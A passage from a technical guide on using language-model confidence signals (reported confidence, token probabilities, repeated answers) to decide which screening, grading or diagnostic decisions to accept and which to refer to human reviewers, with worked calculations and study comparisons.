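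Measuring the error rate takes much less work after a change of model or prompt than after a change of domain, which requires a new checked sample. If the cases are still of the same kind, the human decisions in the old sample remain valid. The team can run the new model or prompt on those cases, count the mistakes above each cutoff and recompute the bounds without any new labeling.

A team can use the same sample to test several versions if it plans for this. Testing five versions requires the same correction as testing five groups, so showing an error rate below 5% takes 90 accepted cases without a mistake instead of 59. This calculation assumes that nobody used the sample to improve the versions. If someone rewrites the prompt after studying the model's mistakes on those 400 cases, the new prompt may fit them better than it fits the rest of the stream, and the team would need fresh cases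 to estimate its error rate fairly.

A supplier may update a model without changing its name or telling the team, so the team should request a fixed version if one is available and otherwise rerun the checked sample at intervals. People being screened may also influence the reported confidence through the text they submit. Rerunning old cases can't reveal a change in the incoming ones, so the team has to keep randomly auditing accepted cases even when the model and prompt stay the same.

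## What token probabilities and repeated answers add

A team that has to retest its cutoff can also reconsider which confidence signal it uses. The best signal is the one that lets the team accept the most cases at a given error rate. Token probabilities and repeated answers are the main alternatives to the confidence number a model writes, and published comparisons differ on which of the three works best.

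### Three calculations for one abstract

Suppose a model excludes an abstract. At the point where it writes its decision, it gives a probability of 0.80 to "exclude", 0.10 to "Exclude", 0.06 to "include" and 0.04 to all other tokens. The two spellings of "exclude" add up to 0.90. Dividing by the total for both decisions gives the normalised probability:

P(exclude) / (P(exclude) + P(include)) = 0.90 / 0.96 = 0.94.

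Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues added up the probabilities of the spellings but did not divide the sum, so their method would give this abstract 0.90. With a cutoff of 0.92, their version refers the abstract, while the version that divides accepts the exclusion.

If four of five repeated runs return "exclude", self-consistency is 0.8. This share tends to overstate how often the model would give that answer, because the same runs are used to choose the answer and to measure its share. For example, a model that gives each of two decisions half the time has an average majority share of 0.69 in five runs. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analyse this bias in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* and propose choosing the answer from one set of runs and measuring its share in another, which would lower the average in this example to 0.5.

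The third calculation combines reported confidence with token probabilities. A model that writes "95" has also given probabilities to other digits. Suppose its first digit was 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and its second was 5 with probability 0.7, 8 with 0.2 and 0 with 0.1. The expected value is

10 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8) + (0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 0) = 93.1,

or a confidence of 0.931. Merdjanovska and colleagues, who propose this method, point out that it is an approximation. The probabilities for the second digit assume that the first was the 9 the model actually wrote, and might have been different after an 8. The method also requires a model that processes each digit as a separate token.

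### What the label probability leaves out

If a model answers immediately, repeated answers mostly give a rough estimate of the probability it assigns to each label. A model that gives "exclude" a probability of 0.94 will write it in about 94 of 100 runs at a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures make the likelier answer more frequent, so at a temperature of 0.6, an answer with a probability of 0.70 appears in about 80 of 100 runs.

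The two signals can differ much more when the model reasons in writing before it decides. If r is the reasoning it writes about case x, then

P(exclude | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(exclude | x, r), with the sum over all possible r.

Suppose the model's reasoning about an abstract ends in "so this study does not qualify" 70% of the time and in the opposite conclusion 30% of the time. After either conclusion, the model gives the matching label a probability of 0.99. A single run will therefore show a label probability of 0.99, even though only about 70% of repeated runs would exclude the abstract. The label probability measures how likely the label is given the reasoning already written, while repeated answers also reflect how often the model reaches that conclusion.

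*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. In most model families, though not Mistral's, training to follow instructions pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer option, whether or not it was right. Among models that reason in writing, gpt-oss and Magistral settled on an option early, and the probabilities of their answer options were similarly extreme. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options as they reasoned, and their probabilities stayed more spread out. These differences were more closely associated with the company that made the model than with the model's size, which suggests that training methods matter, but the study could not test this.

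In a second experiment, the models wrote out their reasoning ten times for each problem. For multiple-choice questions, they judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, which resembles a screening decision. The share of runs that agreed matched accuracy well across models and datasets, while reported confidence was mostly high whether or not the answer was right.

### Which models return token probabilities

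Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities, but users of commercial models depend on what the supplier returns. Hsiao compiled the following table. The last column shows how many candidate tokens the supplier returns probabilities for at each position.

| Model | Release | Token probabilities | Candidates listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | No | – |
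| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on configuration | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | – |
| All Claude models | – | No | – |

Hsiao dates Google's withdrawal to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main text, but to 3.0 Pro in the table and its accompanying text. The table ends before GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so a team considering either should check the supplier's current documentation and send a test request with the settings it plans to use.

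Five candidate tokens are usually enough for a yes-or-no decision, because the two labels and their spelling variants take up most of the probability. The limit affects digit weighting more, since any of ten digits can appear at each position and a list of five leaves out at least half of them. The missing digits matter little if one or two digits have most of the probability.

### Why lower calibration error did not settle the grading comparison

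Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared the three basic signals on student answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. Averaged over seven open models and three datasets, reported confidence had the lowest ECE (0.166), followed by self-consistency (0.229) and token probability (0.235). They conclude that asking a model for its confidence is a practical way to find reliable grades.

The ECE for self-consistency mostly reflects general overconfidence. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, four agreed in 6.1% and three in 4.5%, so average agreement was about 0.97, but the models were right only about 74% of the time. This difference of 0.23 accounts for essentially all of the calibration error, and recalibration on a checked sample could remove most of it. The table's other columns matter more for choosing a cutoff. The table shows averages for the four larger models.

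| Dataset | Signal | ECE | AUROC | Coverage at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Reported confidence | 0.150 | 0.612 | 3.8% |
| RiceChem | Self-consistency | 0.218 | 0.563 | 0.0% |
| RiceChem | Token probability | 0.250 | 0.644 | 0.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Reported confidence | 0.121 | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| SciEntsBank | Self-consistency | 0.198 | 0.550 | 0.4% |
| SciEntsBank | Token probability | 0.215 | 0.657 | 19.8% |
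| Beetle | Reported confidence | 0.156 | 0.635 | 16.6% |
| Beetle | Self-consistency | 0.249 | 0.539 | 0.1% |
| Beetle | Token probability | 0.262 | 0.618 | 1.2% |

Token probability ranked decisions better than reported confidence on RiceChem and SciEntsBank, although it was less well calibrated. These results suggest that extreme label probabilities can retain some information about which answers are right, whereas Müller and colleagues argue that they have lost all of it. A cutoff can separate probabilities of 0.98 and 0.999 even though they fall into the same bin of a calibration plot.

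The better ranking did not lead to more accepted answers. On RiceChem, token probability had the highest AUROC but no usable cutoff, because too many mistakes had the highest confidence. Reported confidence had the highest coverage on all three datasets, which is a stronger argument for it than its ECE. But it still left more than two thirds of the answers for teachers, and the smaller models' average coverage stayed below 10% with every signal. These figures use the error rate observed in the test data, so a cutoff with a statistical guarantee would accept even fewer answers.

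Self-consistency failed because the five answers so rarely disagreed. The larger models were wrong on about 21.7% of SciEntsBank answers. If 89.5% of those decisions were unanimous, the error rate among them would be 12.5% even if all the others were wrong, so no cutoff on five votes could have met the 10% limit.

### What digit weighting restores

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested digit weighting on four classification tasks with Qwen3-32B. On the film reviews, digit weighting increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630. The share of texts that people had to read to reach 98% accuracy fell from 39.7% to 28.1%.

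The table gives averages over all four tasks. The area is measured under the stepped curve that plots accuracy against the share of cases referred, and the cost is relative to asking for a decision alone.

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Area | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Digit weighting | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 | 0.723 | 1.0 |
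| Self-consistency, four runs | 0.573 | 0.296 | 0.683 | 4.0 |
| Average of four reported numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Probabilities for the two likeliest labels | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 2.3 |

Digit weighting hardly changed calibration and raised AUROC by less than one point. It helped mostly by breaking ties, which gives a team more cutoffs to choose from. The team should still test only a short list of cutoffs fixed in advance, for instance spaced by the share of cases each accepts, rather than all 630 values.

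### A comparison that measures something else

Hsiao reports that the old advice to prefer token probabilities does not hold for newer GPT models. One method tested, G-Eval, asks a model to rate a text on a scale and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. The other asks for a true-or-false verdict on the text's quality and a reported confidence, and combines them into a score. Four GPT models scored 17 machine-written summaries of each of 100 documents, and Hsiao compared their rankings with those of expert raters.

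The experts agreed well on whether a summary was faithful to its source, less well on whether it was coherent, and least on whether it covered the important points. Both methods matched the experts less closely where the experts disagreed more. This decline was smaller for G-Eval with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but smaller for reported confidence with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average agreement between reported confidence and the experts also rose steadily from one model to the next.

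This is a reason to use reported confidence for grading quality on a scale, but it doesn't show which signal is better at finding wrong decisions, because a mediocre summary should get a middling score even when the model is sure it is mediocre. The evidence comes from only two older and two newer models, and the methods used different prompts. The supplier's limit on candidate tokens fell from 20 to 5 between the two pairs, which may have removed some of the ratings that G-Eval averages.

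### Repeating a whole diagnosis

Self-consistency did far better in a medical test reported in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026). A model played a doctor who questioned a simulated patient, ordered examinations and tests, and then gave a diagnosis. In the main test, GLM-4.5-Air went through each of 551 cases five times. The cases were based on hospital records and covered seven conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia.

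Because the diagnoses were free text, the study turned each one into an embedding and averaged the similarity between all pairs of runs instead of counting votes. This measure had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.747 for the average token probability of the diagnosis. At a similarity cutoff of 0.90, the system accepted 272 cases (49.4%) and got three wrong, an accuracy of 98.9%. The other 279 cases contained 49 of the 52 mistakes. The strictest cutoff reported for token probability, 0.98, accepted 22.5% of cases at 97.6% accuracy.

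The difference from the grading study plausibly comes from how the answers were produced. A grader reads the same short answer each time and nearly always returns the same verdict. The medical model chose its own questions and tests over as many as ten turns, so small differences could lead it to different evidence and a different diagnosis. Repeating the encounter shows how much the diagnosis varies for this reason. The token probability is taken at the end of a single encounter, so it depends on the evidence the model happened to collect and doesn't account for what it might have collected instead.

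A stress test supports this explanation. When the researchers withheld the patient's history from the simulated patient, it had to invent symptoms, and the model's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement between runs dropped sharply, while token probability changed little and, in pneumonia cases, rose as accuracy fell. A fixed cutoff on agreement would therefore have referred many more cases as the evidence got worse, as a screening team would want.

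The 98.9% still needs some caution because the team did not fix the cutoff beforehand. If they had, three mistakes in 272 cases would support an upper bound of about 2.8% on the error rate. On a harder set of published case reports, with a different model, the best result was 89.9% accuracy at 32% coverage. The team also counted hedging words such as "possible" and "might" instead of asking for numerical confidence, so the study doesn't show that repeated answers would have beaten a reported number.

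The same cutoff can have different effects in different settings. At 0.85, one embedding model accepted 62.6% of cases and another 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. At 0.90, mistakes among accepted cases fell from seven with three runs to three with five runs and one with ten, while coverage fell from 51.7% to 46.3%. Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one.

Token probability added some information where repeated runs disagreed. Among cases with high agreement, accuracy was between 99% and 100% whatever the token probability. A team could therefore combine token probability with agreement for cases where the runs disagree, though it would have to test the combined rule on its own checked sample.

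### Asking the model to check its answer

A team can show the model its answer and ask whether it is true or false, instead of repeating the task, and use the probability the model gives to "true" as the confidence. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open models with multiple-choice questions. Phalod compared it with two signals based on the probabilities of the answer options: the average log-probability per token and the total for the whole option. The table gives AUROC for four of the models with the default prompt.

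| Model | Questions | Self-check | Average per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC science | 0.886 | 0.555 | 0.753 |
| Phi-2 | ARC science | 0.759 | 0.547 | 0.693 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | ARC science | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.533 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | TruthfulQA | 0.608 | 0.590 | 0.659 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.494 | 0.614 | 0.578 |
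| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.363 | 0.562 | 0.503 |

Self-checking helped some models greatly on science questions but was less useful on questions about common misconceptions, where a model may make the same mistake when answering and when checking. TinyLlama was more likely to approve a wrong answer than a right one.

The best result probably overstates what self-checking would add to ordinary screening. Phalod picked the option with the highest average log-probability instead of letting the models write their answers, and Qwen2.5-7B's picks were right only 60.2% of the time. In Shen's test, a Qwen model of the same size got about 88% of ARC science questions right. Many of the mistakes the self-check caught may therefore be ones the model would not have made if asked directly. The total log-probability, which needs no second request, also did about as well as the self-check at a 20%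 error rate on the science questions, where it allowed 67.9% of Qwen's answers to be accepted, compared with 66.6% for the self-check. At a 10% error rate, the self-check did better, with 46.3% against 33.4%.

Müller and colleagues tested a similar check on larger models and longer answers. Many of the models gave "true" a probability near 1 almost every time, with no useful relationship to whether the answer was correct. The self-checks in both studies also depend on token probabilities, so they don't help when those probabilities are unavailable.

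### A second opinion from a trained classifier

A separate classifier could provide information that the language model lacks. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, trained a small classifier on abstracts and the links between similar ones. It labelled each record "include", "exclude" or "maybe", and they added its output to the prompt of GPT-5.4-mini, which made the screening decision. Across eight drug reviews, adding the classifier's output raised the average F1 score by 0.011. Recall was 0.91 without the classifier and 0.92 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

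Even this small gain may not carry over to a new review. The classifier learned from four fifths of the human decisions in each review before judging the rest, so a team using this method would first have to screen most of its records. The language model was also given little information about what to include. In the paper's example, its "screening criteria" were only the name of the drug class and the numbers of records and included studies. The classifier may have supplied information that a proper prompt would have contained.

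The "maybe" label was a weak way to decide which records people should read. It flagged 14.5% of records, which contained 21.1% of the relevant studies. A looser rule flagged 42.2% of records and caught 53.1% of the relevant studies. Flagging the same shares of records at random would have caught about 14.5% and 42.2% of the relevant studies, so both rules were only modestly better than chance. The paper does not report how many of the studies that GPT-5.4-mini missed were among the flagged records, which is the figure a review team would need.

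Rahgozar and Mortezaagha also asked GPT-5.4-mini to reconsider whenever its first response sounded unsure or reported less than high confidence. This happened for 22.2% of records and never changed a decision. They call this decisive evidence that such models cannot sort their own uncertain cases. However, the token counts suggest a fault in the experiment. The second requests should have raised the average by at least 70 tokens per record, but the paper reports 323 tokens with them and 324 without. The software stored responses for reuse under a label that, as described, did not include the request number. It may therefore have returned the first answer again, in which case no decision could have changed.

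### What a team without token probabilities loses

A team that uses Claude, or a Gemini model that returns no token probabilities, mainly loses an easy way to make fine distinctions. It can't weight the possible digits of a reported number by their probabilities or read the label probability from a single response. It could estimate the label probability by repeating a direct question, but 100 runs would estimate a probability of 0.94 only to within about five percentage points.

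The Amazon results suggest two better substitutes. Averaging four reported numbers gave an area of 0.734, almost the same as digit weighting's 0.736, but cost four times as much. Asking for probabilities for the two most likely labels reached 0.731 and cost only about a third more than digit weighting, though the numbers were still heavily clustered, with 93% at the five most common values. Repetition is worth testing on long tasks like the medical one, even when token probabilities are available, because separate runs can collect different evidence.

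### When every run makes the same mistake

More runs give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, but that answer can be wrong. Wang, Xiao and colleagues put three sets of difficult factual questions to five commercial models, asking each question 50 times and grouping answers with the same meaning. On 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, agreement measured on separate runs had a lower calibration error than reported confidence. One of the exceptions was Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where reported confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for agreement. The model's runs agreed 83.5% of the time on average, but its most frequent answer was right for only 48.2% of questions.

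Some of the medical model's mistakes were just as stable. In one case of high blood calcium, it repeatedly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer, when the patient had an overactive parathyroid gland. It favored a familiar explanation and gave too little weight to the evidence against it.

Other apparent mistakes came from the reference labels. In one case, the model consistently diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty pouches on the bowel, and the radiology report supported this. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the record listed diverticulitis and the test counted the model as wrong. High agreement between repeated answers, a high token probability or a reported confidence of 0.99 can't show whether the model or the label is wrong. Someone has to review the evidence and decide the case independently.

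## What referral to humans catches and misses

When a model makes the same mistake consistently, reviewers can correct it only in the cases that reach them, and they make mistakes of their own. A team therefore has to count the wrong final decisions in both the accepted and the reviewed cases.

### Counting the mistakes that remain

Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases and gets 600 wrong. The cutoff accepts 8,000 cases, including 240 of the mistakes, and refers the other 2,000, including 360. If reviewers correct three quarters of the mistakes in the referred cases and add none, 90 remain there, which with the 240 in the accepted cases makes 330. Better reviewers could bring the total down to 240 but no further, because nobody reads the accepted cases.

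Real reviewers also overturn some decisions that were right. Let A be the number of mistakes among accepted cases, and let M and G be the numbers of wrong and right model decisions among referred cases. If reviewers correct a share s of the wrong decisions and spoil a share u of the right ones, the total number of mistakes is

A + (1 − s)M + uG.

If reviewers correct 75% of the wrong decisions referred to them (s = 0.75) but also overturn 5% of the right ones (u = 0.05), they turn 82 of the 1,640 right decisions into mistakes. The total number of mistakes is then 412, compared with 330 if they overturned no right decisions. If they overturned about 16.5% of the right decisions, they would add as many mistakes as they corrected.

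Raising the cutoff helps only if reviewers correct more mistakes among the newly referred cases than they add. If the model is wrong on a share e of those cases, the condition is se > u(1 − e), or

e > u / (s + u).

The limit is 6.25% for reviewers who change 5% of correct decisions to wrong ones. Suppose the 1,000 accepted cases nearest the cutoff contain 100 mistakes, the next 1,000 contain 50, and the remaining 6,000 contain 90.

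| Coverage | Mistakes among accepted cases | Total, reviewers add none | Total, reviewers spoil 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 80% | 240 | 330 | 412 |
| 70% | 140 | 255 | 382 |
| 60% | 90 | 218 | 392 |
| 0% | 0 | 150 | 620 |

If reviewers add no mistakes, every extra referral helps. If they turn 5% of correct decisions into mistakes, the total number of mistakes is lowest at 70% coverage, and referring every case would leave more mistakes than using the model alone.

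The table's figures hold only if reviewers work equally well however many cases they get. Suppose the same people have to read 3,000 cases in the time they had for 2,000, and the share of mistakes they correct falls from 75% to 50%. Even if they introduce no new mistakes, 230 of the 460 referred mistakes would remain, and the total would rise from 330 to 370. The higher cutoff would reduce the total only if reviewers still corrected more than about 59% of the mistakes referred to them.

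### Choosing tweets for a disaster manager

A team can also set the cutoff by first deciding how much reviewers will check, as dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) did in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*. Four models judged whether tweets were useful for humanitarian aid, using 500 tweets from each of six disasters, and gave the probability that each decision was right. The study assigned the fifth of the tweets with the lowest probabilities to a hypothetical disaster manager and counted every tweet the manager checked as correct. The table shows average accuracy over the six disasters.

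| Model | No review | Random fifth checked | Least confident fifth checked | Best possible fifth checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 86% | 90% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 79% | 87% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 78% | 80% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 75% | 77% | 89% |

The 20% of items that GPT-4o was least sure of contained about half of its mistakes. For Llama and Mistral the figure was about a quarter, little better than the 20% that a random choice would catch. On tweets about a cyclone in Vanuatu, Mistral's selection did slightly worse than a random one. GPT-4o's result for an earthquake in Pakistan is slightly above the best possible value, so its average may be a little too high. Referral caught a larger share of GPT-4o's mistakes than of GPT-4o-mini's, but GPT-4o-mini made fewer mistakes before review and still had fewer after it.

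dela Cruz and colleagues say that their estimates are probably too optimistic, because a real manager would miss some mistakes. If the manager corrected three quarters of them and added none, GPT-4o would reach 84% instead of 87%. Even that may be generous. In a second task, the models sorted tweets into five types of information, and the tweets they selected for checking were often ones that fitted more than one type. A person could easily disagree with the reference label on those too.

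The models could also choose directly from a list of 25, 50 or 100 tweets. This was much faster. Llama took about 3 seconds to choose from 100 tweets, compared with 18 seconds to rate them one by one. But the choice changed when the researchers shuffled the list, and the models sometimes returned the wrong number of tweets or altered the tweets' identifiers. The researchers took a majority vote over ten shuffled lists, which would probably cancel out the time saved.

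### Loon Lens: higher precision, the same missing studies

In abstract screening, the kinds of mistakes that human review catches matter as much as how many it catches. Loon Lens is a screening program that uses several AI agents and rates its confidence in each decision as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on the number and type of agents as well as how confident they are, so it is not purely model-reported confidence. *Agentic AI for Streamlining Title and Abstract Screening* (Disher, Janoudi and Rada, 2024) estimated the effect of having people review the low- and medium-confidence decisions. It used 3,796 records from eight reviews by Canada's Drug Agency. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

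| Confidence | Records | Error rate | Wrong inclusions | Wrong exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 108 | 65% | 69 | 1 |
| Medium | 86 | 38% | 33 | 0 |
| High | 669 | 5.2% | 33 | 2 |
| Very high | 2,933 | 1.1% | 32 | 0 |

The ratings separated right decisions from wrong ones well. People would catch 103 of the 170 mistakes by reading only 194 abstracts, about 5% of the total. Precision, the share of inclusions that are right, would rise from 62.97% to 81.4%.

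But 102 of those 103 mistakes were wrong inclusions. Correcting all 103 would raise precision, the share of inclusions that are right, from 63.0% (284 of 451) to 81.4% (285 of 350). If the reviewers had removed the 102 wrong inclusions but missed the one wrongly excluded study, precision would still round to 81.4% (284 of 349). Precision doesn't count wrongly excluded studies, so it can rise a great deal even if review recovers none of them.

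Human review would recover one of the three relevant records that the program excluded. The program had rated its confidence in the other two exclusions "high", and to find them people would have to read all 593 exclusions with that rating. Reading 194 abstracts to avoid 102 unnecessary full texts may still be worthwhile, and review had little to recover because the program missed only three of 287 relevant records. But referral could improve precision just as much for a program that missed many more with equally high confidence.

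The estimate also treats reviewers as perfect, because it uses their original decisions as the standard of correctness. The result is early and needs an independent test, because Disher and colleagues planned the analysis after the data existed, and two of the three had worked on the earlier validation of Loon Lens that supplied the data.

### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on referred ones, which may be hard for people too. Their accuracy also depends on what the software tells them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied both effects using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model classified the images by whether they contained animals and referred those on which its confidence was low. The researchers chose 80 referred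 images, half of which the model had got wrong, and showed them to 198 people recruited online. Each person saw some images with no message, some with only a note that the model had referred the image, some with only the model's prediction, and some with both.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people concentrate harder. Seeing the model's prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. On images the model had got wrong, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

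When people saw only the model's prediction, their accuracy fell by 8.7 points if it was wrong and rose by 5.1 points if it was right. Bondi and colleagues attribute this difference to how often people's own judgements matched the model's before they saw its answer. Those judgements matched about 70% of its right predictions, which left less room for improvement, but only 45% of its wrong ones. People also followed the model more when they were less sure of their own judgement.

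Even without seeing the prediction, people were right on only 50.5% of the images the model got wrong and 66.3% of those it got right. In the formula above, s is therefore about 0.5 and u about 0.34, so review would reduce mistakes only if the model were wrong on more than 40% of the referred images. The images were exceptionally hard and the reviewers were not specialists, so abstract screeners should do much better. But a team whose reviewers are right on 95% of ordinary cases still can't assume that s is 0.75.

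Displaying the model's confidence next to its answer can increase people's overconfidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to answer yes-or-no questions that required reasoning and to estimate the probability that their answers were right. Some then saw a language model's answer, some saw its answer and its reported confidence, and all could revise their own answers. Both kinds of help raised accuracy, by 5.6 to 7 points, with no significant difference between them. But people's overconfidence, the gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy, grew by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence.

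The effect was least favourable where the model was less sure. When its confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answer did not make people more accurate, but it did make them more overconfident. With a cutoff of 0.90, these cases would go to reviewers. More detailed displays would not obviously fix this. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the model more often, but there was no evidence that they got better at spotting its errors. Showing uncertainty about relations within the answer led people to follow fewer links and make fewer web searches. A single uncertainty signal for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers, unlike the confidence numbers in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, so the effect depends on what the display shows.

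Hiding a model's answer doesn't guarantee that people will judge as they would without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and the clinicians chose the treatments. An older kind of AI model, not a language model, predicted each condition separately. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". The table shows results for the conditions whose predictions the software marked for hiding.

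| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction hidden, with notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the notice as a hint that the condition was absent, or focused on the conditions whose predictions they could still see. The increase in missed treatments appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used such tools, though the study was too small to test that difference. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the differences from that baseline.

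The notice helped the Serengeti volunteers look for animals but led the clinicians to undertreat. The volunteers judged one thing at a time, as abstract screeners do, while the clinicians had to combine hidden predictions with visible ones. A tool that fills in several fields and leaves the doubtful ones blank is closer to the clinical case. Both experiments support hiding the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision. A team could also mix referred cases with accepted cases drawn for audits, without labelling either, so that reviewers can't treat a referral as a hint.

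### Longer waits and more mistakes for some groups

A cutoff can treat groups unequally in two ways. One group may have to wait for human review more often, or it may get more wrong decisions that nobody checks. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of both in a test of software for sorting orthopaedic notes. The test used 5,000 notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The software referred a note to a human if the classifier's probability was below 0.60, if the note did not support the diagnosis, or if its language looked irregular, such as when it mixed scripts. The last column of the table combines coverage with the accepted error rate.

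| Language | Accuracy before referral | Referred | Accepted error rate | Unreviewed mistakes per 1,000 notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2% | 25% | 14.6% | 110 |
| Hindi | 71.8% | 28% | 15.4% | 111 |
| Punjabi | 69.5% | 30% | 16.8% | 118 |

The software referred Punjabi notes to people more often than English ones, yet the Punjabi notes it accepted still had a higher error rate. The difference in referrals is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the difference in error rates could be. Language may not be the cause of either, because most Punjabi notes concerned the spine and most of the others concerned the hip. There is also an unexplained gap in accuracy, since the classifier was right on about 88% of the full test set but only 71.5% of these 5,000 notes. A random sample of this size would not differ so much by chance.

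Reducing the inequality in error rates can increase the inequality in referrals. A higher cutoff for Punjabi notes could lower the error rate among those accepted, but it would send even more of them to human reviewers. If few reviewers read Punjabi, those notes would wait longer or get a more hurried review.

These figures come from a classifier trained for the task, and a language model's reported confidence could behave differently. Ali and colleagues also gave the notes to three general language models without further training. The best, from DeepSeek, was right on 66% of English notes and 56% of Punjabi ones, but the researchers did not measure its confidence. If a model reported equally high confidence in both languages, a cutoff would refer the same share of each and let through more mistakes in Punjabi. A team should therefore compare groups on both the referral rate and the error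 rate among accepted notes.

### Reasons to refer a confident decision

A referral rule that ignores confidence can catch some of the 240 accepted mistakes in the worked example, which even better reviewers would miss because those records never reach them. The simplest such rule refers all cases of certain types, as Meta promised to do for the advertising accounts of Brazil's presidential candidates. A review team could do the same for records without an abstract, if its checked sample shows that the model often gets them wrong. The rule should depend on a fact that the model doesn't decide, unlike the risk levels in the child-welfare prototype, which the model set.

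Another rule refers cases to a human when evidence is missing. The orthopaedic software checks each diagnosis against a clinician-reviewed dictionary of symptoms and anatomical terms in the three languages, and refers a note that contains too little support for the diagnosis or contradicts it. A screening tool could similarly refer an exclusion if the model can't point to a passage in the abstract showing that the study fails a criterion. This wouldn't catch a model that quotes the right passage but misreads it.

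Ali and colleagues compared a confidence cutoff alone with all three of their triggers together. The cutoff alone accepted 75% of the 5,000 notes at 80.2% accuracy, and the full set of triggers accepted 72.3% at 84.4%. The full set therefore referred 135 more notes and left about 178 fewer mistakes unreviewed. Since 135 notes can't contain 178 mistakes, it must also have accepted some notes that the cutoff alone referred. Ali and colleagues report that they configured the rules separately, so the comparison can't show how much each trigger adds. With all three triggers, 564 mistakes remained among the accepted notes. If reviewers corrected 70% of the 861 referred mistakes, an illustrative assumption in the paper, and added none, 822 notes would still have a wrong diagnosis.

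A second system can reveal confident mistakes if it doesn't share them. Suppose that in the worked example it disagrees with 40% of the 240 wrong accepted decisions and 5% of the 7,760 right ones. Referring the disagreements adds 484 cases with 96 mistakes, an error rate of about 20%, slightly higher than among the cases already referred. If reviewers correct three quarters of those mistakes and add none, the total number of mistakes falls from 330 to 258. Raising the cutoff to refer another 1,000 cases would bring it to 255, but reviewers would have about twice as many extra cases to read. If the second system shared nearly all of the first one's mistakes, referring its disagreements would mostly add work, so a team has to measure the overlap on its checked sample. Two models from the same family may share more mistakes than two from different companies, but even models from different companies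 can make the same mistakes.

Random selection corrects few mistakes. A random 400 of the 8,000 accepted cases would contain about 12 mistakes, and the reviewers would correct nine of them. Random selection is useful because it shows how many mistakes the other rules let through.

### Human involvement under EU law

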